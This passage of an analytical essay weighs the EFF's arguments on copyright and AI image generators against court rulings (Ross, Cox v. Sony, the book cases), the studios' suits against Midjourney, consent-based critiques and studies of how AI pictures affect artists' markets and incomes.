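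How much this matters for image generators is in dispute. The court stressed that Ross's tool wasn't generative, though lawyers expect plaintiffs in other AI cases to test the reasoning almost at once, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Kevin Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, gives the copyright owners' view in his title. For the other side, Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use and says the court also got merger wrong. (Merger is the rule that nobody can own the wording of an idea that can be put in only a few ways.)

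The differences between headnotes and pictures don't all favour one side. Unlike Ross, Stable Diffusion makes something new, which helps Stability on transformative use. But a painting is far more creative than a one-sentence summary of a court's holding, and the law protects creative works more strongly. Competition is the hardest to compare. Ross set out to replace a product with another of the same kind. Stable Diffusion doesn't replace *Sarah's Scribbles* in that way, but it may well replace a stock photograph, so the ruling looks more useful to Getty than to the artists.

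Getty lost some of that advantage by moving its case from Delaware to California. The Third Circuit's decisions bind federal courts in Delaware but not in California, so Judge Thompson can choose whether to follow the Ross decision. Ross has said it will ask the Supreme Court to hear the case, but no petition had turned up by early October, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court to review* (2026).

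### The government and EFF take sides

In May 2025, before either of the book rulings, the US Copyright Office published its view that some training would be fair use and some wouldn't. It was most doubtful about companies that copy huge numbers of works to make commercial products that compete with those works, especially if they get the works illegally. It also said that a model's weights may infringe where the model has memorised a substantial amount of protected expression. This is narrower than the artists' claim about every training picture, but it leaves more room for liability than Walsh's "probably not".

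The Office also accepted market dilution, while admitting that the theory was new. EFF objected that the Office had misunderstood fair use, since copyright protects owners from copies of their work, not from competition by new work. The objection is serious because, for most of its history, the fourth factor has concerned substitutes for a particular work, and a large number of unrelated pictures doesn't substitute for any one work in the usual sense. The reply is that no earlier copying produced competitors on this scale, so the older cases had no reason to consider it. The report doesn't bind any court, and Chhabria and Alsup took opposite views of dilution within weeks.

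In September 2026 the Justice Department filed a statement supporting OpenAI, so two parts of the federal government now appear to favour different sides. Ross cited the department's position in its own appeal, and Thomson Reuters replied that the position didn't help Ross's fair use defence, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. Ross lost the appeal. Such a statement is only the government's opinion, though judges may find it persuasive.

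EFF has continued to argue Walsh's side in court. In 2026 it filed a brief supporting Anthropic against music publishers, who had sued over song lyrics and alleged that Claude would recite them. The publishers are close to the kind of plaintiff Walsh conceded had the strongest case, an owner whose work the model has reproduced. EFF can consistently defend the training and still accept liability for a particular output, but it is now defending a company on less favourable facts than those in the essay.

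### Darth Vader and the makers of tools

Film studios have presented AI pictures that match copyrighted work, which Walsh found missing from the first two lawsuits. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in Los Angeles in June 2025, and Warner Bros. Discovery sued in September. Disney and Universal's complaint includes many recognisable Midjourney pictures of Darth Vader, Elsa, Shrek and the Minions. Midjourney has pleaded fair use.

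These pictures needn't match any frame of any film. US copyright covers a sufficiently distinctive character as well as individual pictures of it, so the owner can object to Darth Vader in a pose nobody has drawn before. Carlini and colleagues would not have counted such a picture as a copy, for the same reason they excluded the new portrait of Barack Obama. Walsh's "less than one in a million" therefore has little bearing on how often a generator produces somebody's character. When the prompt names the character, the generator may produce it nearly every time.

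Copyrighted characters also weaken two of Walsh's other arguments. The file-size argument is about storing five billion separate pictures, but a model needs to learn Darth Vader only once, from thousands of different pictures. Walsh's point that the model takes very little from each picture holds only if each picture is considered separately, and Disney can point to everything the model learned from all the pictures of one character. Removing duplicates wouldn't help much, because the pictures are all different.

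This helps most artists less than it helps Disney. Andersen might benefit, because her comic has a recurring heroine with dark hair, big eyes and a striped shirt. Grzegorz Rutkowski, a painter who joined the case in the amended complaint, is known for fantasy scenes in a classical style. He has no such character, so Walsh's account of what copyright leaves free still holds for him.

If a user asks for Darth Vader, Walsh would hold the user responsible, not the company. The Supreme Court moved the law partway toward that position in March 2026, in *Cox v. Sony*. Record companies had sued an internet provider that kept serving customers it knew were pirating music, and the Court ruled for the provider. It held that secondary liability requires a company to intend the infringement, as shown by encouraging it or offering a service tailored to it, and that knowing some customers infringe isn't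 enough.

The decision makes the artists' inducement claim harder. In 2024 Orrick let the claim proceed partly because the artists alleged that Stable Diffusion was built to infringe, which sounds like a service tailored to infringement. But they didn't dispute that it has many lawful uses, and a product with substantial lawful uses generally doesn't count as tailored to infringement. The artists would therefore have to show that the companies encouraged infringement, and their main evidence of that against Stability was Mostaque's boast. Midjourney's list of 4,700 names shows more active promotion, but it promoted imitating styles, which isn't copyright infringement.

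The studios can get around *Cox* because they also accuse Midjourney of infringing directly, by making and delivering the pictures itself. Stability released a model that people can download and run on their own computers, so the user plainly does the copying. Midjourney runs its model on its own servers and sends the user the picture. Walsh treats toolmakers and service providers alike, but a court could reasonably hold only the service provider liable.

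## Would wider copyright protect artists?

EFF makes two independent arguments that wider copyright would hurt artists. Walsh's essay makes the legal argument that a rule strict enough to cover image generators would also cover human artists. The companion post makes the economic argument that large companies would end up holding any new right to control training.

### Copying a favourite artist's eyes

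Walsh, writing for EFF, calls the theory in the class action "extremely dangerous for artists". It is currently legal and common for an illustrator to copy the way a favourite artist draws eyes. That could become infringement if a court held that a picture is a derivative work whenever it takes any aspect of someone else's art, even if the two aren't substantially similar.

This is a good objection to the claim that everything a generator produces is a derivative work. The US legal definition of a derivative work doesn't mention the tool used to make it, so a court could hardly drop the similarity test for software and keep it for people. Judge Orrick rejected the claim about generators in October 2023, which removed most of the danger.

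But the artists could also win if a court held that downloading billions of pictures to train a commercial product isn't fair use. That ruling would concern the copying of whole pictures, not what later pictures look like, so imitating the way someone draws eyes would stay legal. The nearest human equivalent, saving other people's pictures in a reference folder, also makes copies, but a court that weighs purpose and market effect could easily treat a folder of 200 pictures differently. Walsh warns that the other theories in the two lawsuits would interfere with research, search engines and software that has to work with older software. That interference would be serious, but it would mostly affect people other than artists.

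Only the trade mark claim against Midjourney comes close to giving anyone control of a style. Six months after the essay, Walsh opposed new protection for style in EFF's answers to the US Copyright Office, *Comments of Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2023). Walsh wrote that copyright owners can already control sequels and even individual characters, and that style is too elusive to protect as well.

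### A right to sign away

EFF's companion post predicts that if developers needed permission to train on copyrighted work, generators would at first get worse or vanish, which would take some pressure off artists' wages. Then the few companies that commission most illustration would add a clause to their standard contracts requiring artists to hand over the right to train on their work. Artists have little bargaining power, so they would sign. The companies would train their own models and stop hiring the artists. Open models would meanwhile disappear, and a child who wanted to make a comic from text prompts would have no way to.

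As evidence, Walsh writes that game companies were already making voice actors waive control over AI training at the start of each recording session. Walsh adds that Getty's largest expense is the fees it pays to creative workers, which gives it a strong reason to replace them.

EFF's Tori Noble repeated the argument in a post that Techdirt republished as *AI And Copyright* (2025). She borrows her colleague Cory Doctorow's comparison of giving creators new rights to giving a bullied child more lunch money for the bully to take. She cites music streaming as a precedent. Spotify gave the major record labels a combined 18 per cent of the company, and she says musicians rarely benefited from such arrangements. She notes that Getty released a generator trained on its own library shortly after suing Stability. *ARTificial* (2024), a law-review essay, also doubts that the money would get past the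 usual intermediaries, but accepts that AI companies have used artists' work unethically.

The prediction about contracts is believable, but it proves less than EFF suggests. If training is fair use, a company can already train on its illustrators' pictures without a contract clause or payment. The illustrators may lose their jobs either way. A training right changes who else can build a generator, so the clearest losers would be small developers and the public. An illustrator short of commissions might even prefer fewer generators.

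The prediction also doesn't cover artists who own their back catalogues and don't work for large companies. They could refuse permission or charge for it. Walsh told the Copyright Office that asking every owner isn't feasible, because copyright attaches automatically to all sorts of amateur work. Charging wouldn't bring each artist much. A billion dollars shared equally among the two billion pictures in Stable Diffusion's English-caption set would be 50 cents a picture, or $250 for an artist with 500 of them.

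Being able to refuse permission may be worth more to artists. The illustrator Steven Zapata, who made the artists' case before either lawsuit, points to Stability's own music generator. According to an article he quotes in *The End of Art*, the team behind it used only copyright-free and volunteered recordings, partly because a model that memorised copyrighted music could cause legal trouble. So a developer could do without unauthorised recordings when it feared the copyright owners. Zapata says he would contribute to an image generator built the same way, from public-domain pictures, commissioned pictures and pictures by artists who had opted in for pay.

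Some replies address Noble's post directly. Kip Currier, who writes a copyright blog, objects that exempting technology companies from licensing favours them over the people who make the work (Currier (2025), in *AI and Copyright*). A Techdirt reader called Arianity makes the sharper point that if creators lack bargaining power, the remedy is to give them more of it, not to treat their rights as unimportant. Arianity also observes that big technology companies aren't arguing very hard for the advantage that licensing would supposedly give them. This doesn't refute EFF, because a company can benefit from a barrier to competitors and still prefer free material, but it does suggest that the companies expect licences to cost them more than the barrier is worth.

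### Students, machines and consent

Walsh thinks a model should be allowed to learn a style, as a human student is. Zapata answers that people enjoy making art and improve by copying, while a machine gains nothing from either, so he sees no reason to give it the same freedom. He also argues that a generator can copy exactly, while a person who tries to copy a Michelangelo drawing will fail.

The point about exact copying is a weak objection to Stable Diffusion, which seldom reproduces a whole picture. The point about who benefits is stronger, but the freedom at stake belongs to the people who build and use generators, and some of them are artists. EFF (2026) lists several, including Nettrice Gaskins, whose AI-assisted portrait of the novelist Octavia Butler went on display at San Francisco's airport.

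In *AI Art is Theft* (2024), the philosopher Trystan Goetze makes a more careful case. Goetze rejects most of the usual accusations. "Heist" is the wrong word because nobody has lost a picture. Generators copy particular pictures too rarely for plagiarism to be the main complaint, and human beginners also imitate styles. Goetze's remaining charge is theft of labour, because a developer who builds a product from other people's pictures resembles a baker who uses stolen grain.

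Human artists also use one another's pictures, so it seems that either all art is theft or none is. Goetze replies that artists post pictures on the understanding that other people will learn from them, but that this understanding did not cover training generators, so the developers should have asked permission. Goetze adds that a human artist uses a few references and works slowly, while a generator draws on its whole training set and can crowd out its competitors.

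The argument from shared understandings would also make image search theft. Artists had no such understanding with search companies when the companies first copied their pictures, yet few people call that copying theft. The difference is probably that a search engine sends people to the artist, while a generator may take customers away. Goetze's case therefore depends mainly on scale and its effect on the market.

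Walsh's comments to the Copyright Office reject both as legal points. Walsh writes that the volume of training material "does not affect the analysis" and that the only market that counts is the one for the particular work copied. The essay did not include this answer on market harm. Judge Chhabria took the opposite view in *Kadrey*.

Some artists care about being asked at least as much as about being paid. Ortiz told a Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that AI companies had used her work without her consent, credit or pay. She had told the *New York Times*, in a remark Goetze quotes, that the pictures felt "like my identity". Goetze thinks taking such work without permission treats the artist merely as a means to someone else's ends. Royalties wouldn't fix everything, because the artists would still lose opportunities to earn a living from their craft.

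EFF's economic argument doesn't address artists who want to refuse, since it doesn't matter to them who would receive the fee. Walsh's legal argument does apply to them, because "There is no opting out of fair use". A critic can quote a novel in a hostile review without the novelist's consent, and there would be few hostile reviews if consent were required. That is a good reason not to require consent for every use of a work, but it doesn't settle whether training should require it.

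*AI Art and its Impact on Artists*, a 2023 paper by Harry Jiang and other researchers, recommends measures short of a veto, namely making companies disclose their training data and developing tools that help artists keep their work out of it. A disclosure law wouldn't require any change to the scope of copyright, so EFF's two arguments don't apply to it. Zapata points out that keeping work out does nothing about models that companies have already released.

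### What has happened to artists' work

Walsh told the Copyright Office that generators might displace some demand at the low end of some creative markets. The best test so far comes from a large stock-image site that began accepting AI pictures in December 2022. The site required sellers to label them and banned them from some of its markets, including those for pictures containing brand names. In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) compared changes in the markets that admitted AI pictures with changes in those that didn't, so anything that affected the whole site equally, such as a bad year for advertising, should cancel out. The sample had 3.2 million images from 62,000 producers, according to Waikar's *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (2025).

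Goldberg presented newer figures in May 2026, for what looks like the same study. The abstract, in the Ryan Institute's *AI & Innovation Speaker Series* (2026), gives these effects beside the earlier ones:

| Effect of admitting AI pictures | 2025 paper | 2026 abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Total sales | +39% | +82% |
| Sales of pictures made without AI | fell substantially | −28% |
| Active artists not using AI | −23% | −29% |

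The estimates have changed a good deal in size between versions, but not in direction. On the newer figures, a market that would have sold 100 pictures without AI sells 182, 72 made without AI and 110 with it. About three in four AI sales were extra, and the rest replaced pictures made without AI. EFF's companion post had claimed that for every AI picture that loses an artist a commission, "countless more" deprive nobody of a living. On these figures the number is about three, though EFF was also thinking of pictures that people make for themselves, which never reach a stock site. Some of the artists who disappear from the count may also have switched to AI instead of leaving.

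The study measures how AI pictures affect a market, regardless of what the generators were trained on. A generator trained entirely on licensed pictures would probably take many of the same sales. MSI's *Is GenAI Content Creation Fair Use?*, a summary of the research, suggests that wider copyright could reduce the damage by making AI pictures more expensive to produce. Artists working without AI fared better in markets for pictures of people, where the law requires a release from the person shown. This hints that legal requirements can help.

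Illustrators on Pixiv, an art-sharing site, have also posted less. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, found that the drop was larger among those who drew from franchises popular with AI users, such as Pokémon. Wider copyright would be an odd remedy for these illustrators, since many of them draw characters that someone else owns.

Surveys of income give less consistent results. Ocula's *Generative AI Has Taken Work From Almost Half of UK Illustrators* (2026) reports that almost half of the British illustrators in a 2026 survey by their trade association said they had lost work to AI. The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI* reports that about 12 per cent of creative professionals in Japan said AI had reduced their income over the past year. Part of the gap arises because the surveys asked different questions, and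 someone who loses one job to AI has lost work even if their income doesn't fall. PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) describes a survey of a British photographers' association in which 58 per cent had lost work to AI, yet respondents' income had risen by 10 per cent. Only a fifth of the association's members replied, and photographers who had given up the profession were unlikely to be among them.

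For *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) surveyed 378 artists and checked that they were professionals. Of these, 54 per cent thought AI had reduced their income and 43 per cent reported no effect. The researchers found most respondents through social media and told them the subject in advance, and they admit that this probably attracted people with grievances.

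By contrast, Makridis's *Creative Work In The Age Of Generative AI* (2026) finds that US employment data are more consistent with AI changing artists' tasks than with AI immediately replacing them. Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion, but Adobe sells AI tools to artists.

### Who gets the money

The largest copyright payment so far is the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay in *Bartz*. AP (2026) puts it at about $3,000 a book for more than 482,000 books, and by July 2026 authors or publishers had claimed 91 per cent of them. By default, the author and publisher of an ordinary trade book split the payment equally. The official settlement website said in November that it expected to send the first instalment, about 70 per cent of each award, in the week of 23 November.

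This counts against the lunch-money comparison, since the bully takes everything and an author here keeps half. But the circumstances were unusual. Anthropic was settling claims over pirated copies, after Judge Alsup had held that the training was fair use. Authors brought the case themselves and a judge had to approve the terms, unlike those of a publisher's standard contract. The settlement also covered only books with registered copyrights. Many illustrators never register their pictures, and Ortiz and McKernan had already lost their copyright claims for that reason.

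Ordinary licences seem closer to what EFF predicted. When the music industry began settling its disputes with AI companies in late 2025, the record labels signed the deals, Universal with Udio and Warner with Suno. Both labels said musicians could choose whether to take part, which is better than EFF predicted if the labels keep their word. Stock images look less promising. The site that Goldberg and Lam studied sets the prices and pays contributors 33 per cent of the net price of an ordinary licence. Contributors seem unlikely to get better terms for AI training.

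### Bargaining instead

EFF would rather have stronger labour, privacy and antitrust laws than wider copyright. Its *Search Engines, AI, And The Long Fight Over Fair Use* (2026) calls protecting workers through economic change a core function of government. Most of this is too general to judge. The companion post gives one detailed example, the American screenwriters' union, the Writers Guild of America, which was renegotiating its contract when the post came out.

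The guild proposed that AI text could neither replace a writer nor count as source material for an adaptation. The guild holds that AI output has no copyright, so a studio that used AI instead of a writer would save a fee but have no copyright in the script. EFF called this "a major poison pill". The proposal uses the existing limits of copyright to help writers, without widening it.

After a 148-day strike, the guild won much of what it wanted in September 2023. Under the contract, AI can't write or rewrite scripts. Studios must tell writers when material they give them is AI-generated, and they can't force writers to use AI. Bargaining gave the writers some protection for their jobs, but it didn't settle whether studios may train models on scripts, and the guild only reserved its right to object. Training is also the central issue in the artists' lawsuit.

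Most illustrators would struggle to do the same. Of the artists Jiang and colleagues surveyed, 38 per cent worked in an industry with organised labour and only 12 per cent belonged to a union. American freelancers who agree on minimum prices also risk breaking antitrust law, which EFF wants to strengthen against large companies. If EFF wants bargaining to give artists the protection they expect from copyright, it needs to explain how freelancers could bargain.

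EFF buys a small amount of illustration itself, and a note on its images says that people make all of them, with very rare exceptions. Its designers prefer the look and process of human-made art, and they want the images to be as authentic as the writing. They also say that generators can, in rare cases, produce copyrighted pictures, which could conflict with the free licence EFF puts on its images. Walsh also thinks such copies are rare, but has argued that users who copy unknowingly shouldn't be liable. EFF's designers are therefore avoiding a dispute that Walsh, an EFF lawyer, thinks they should win.
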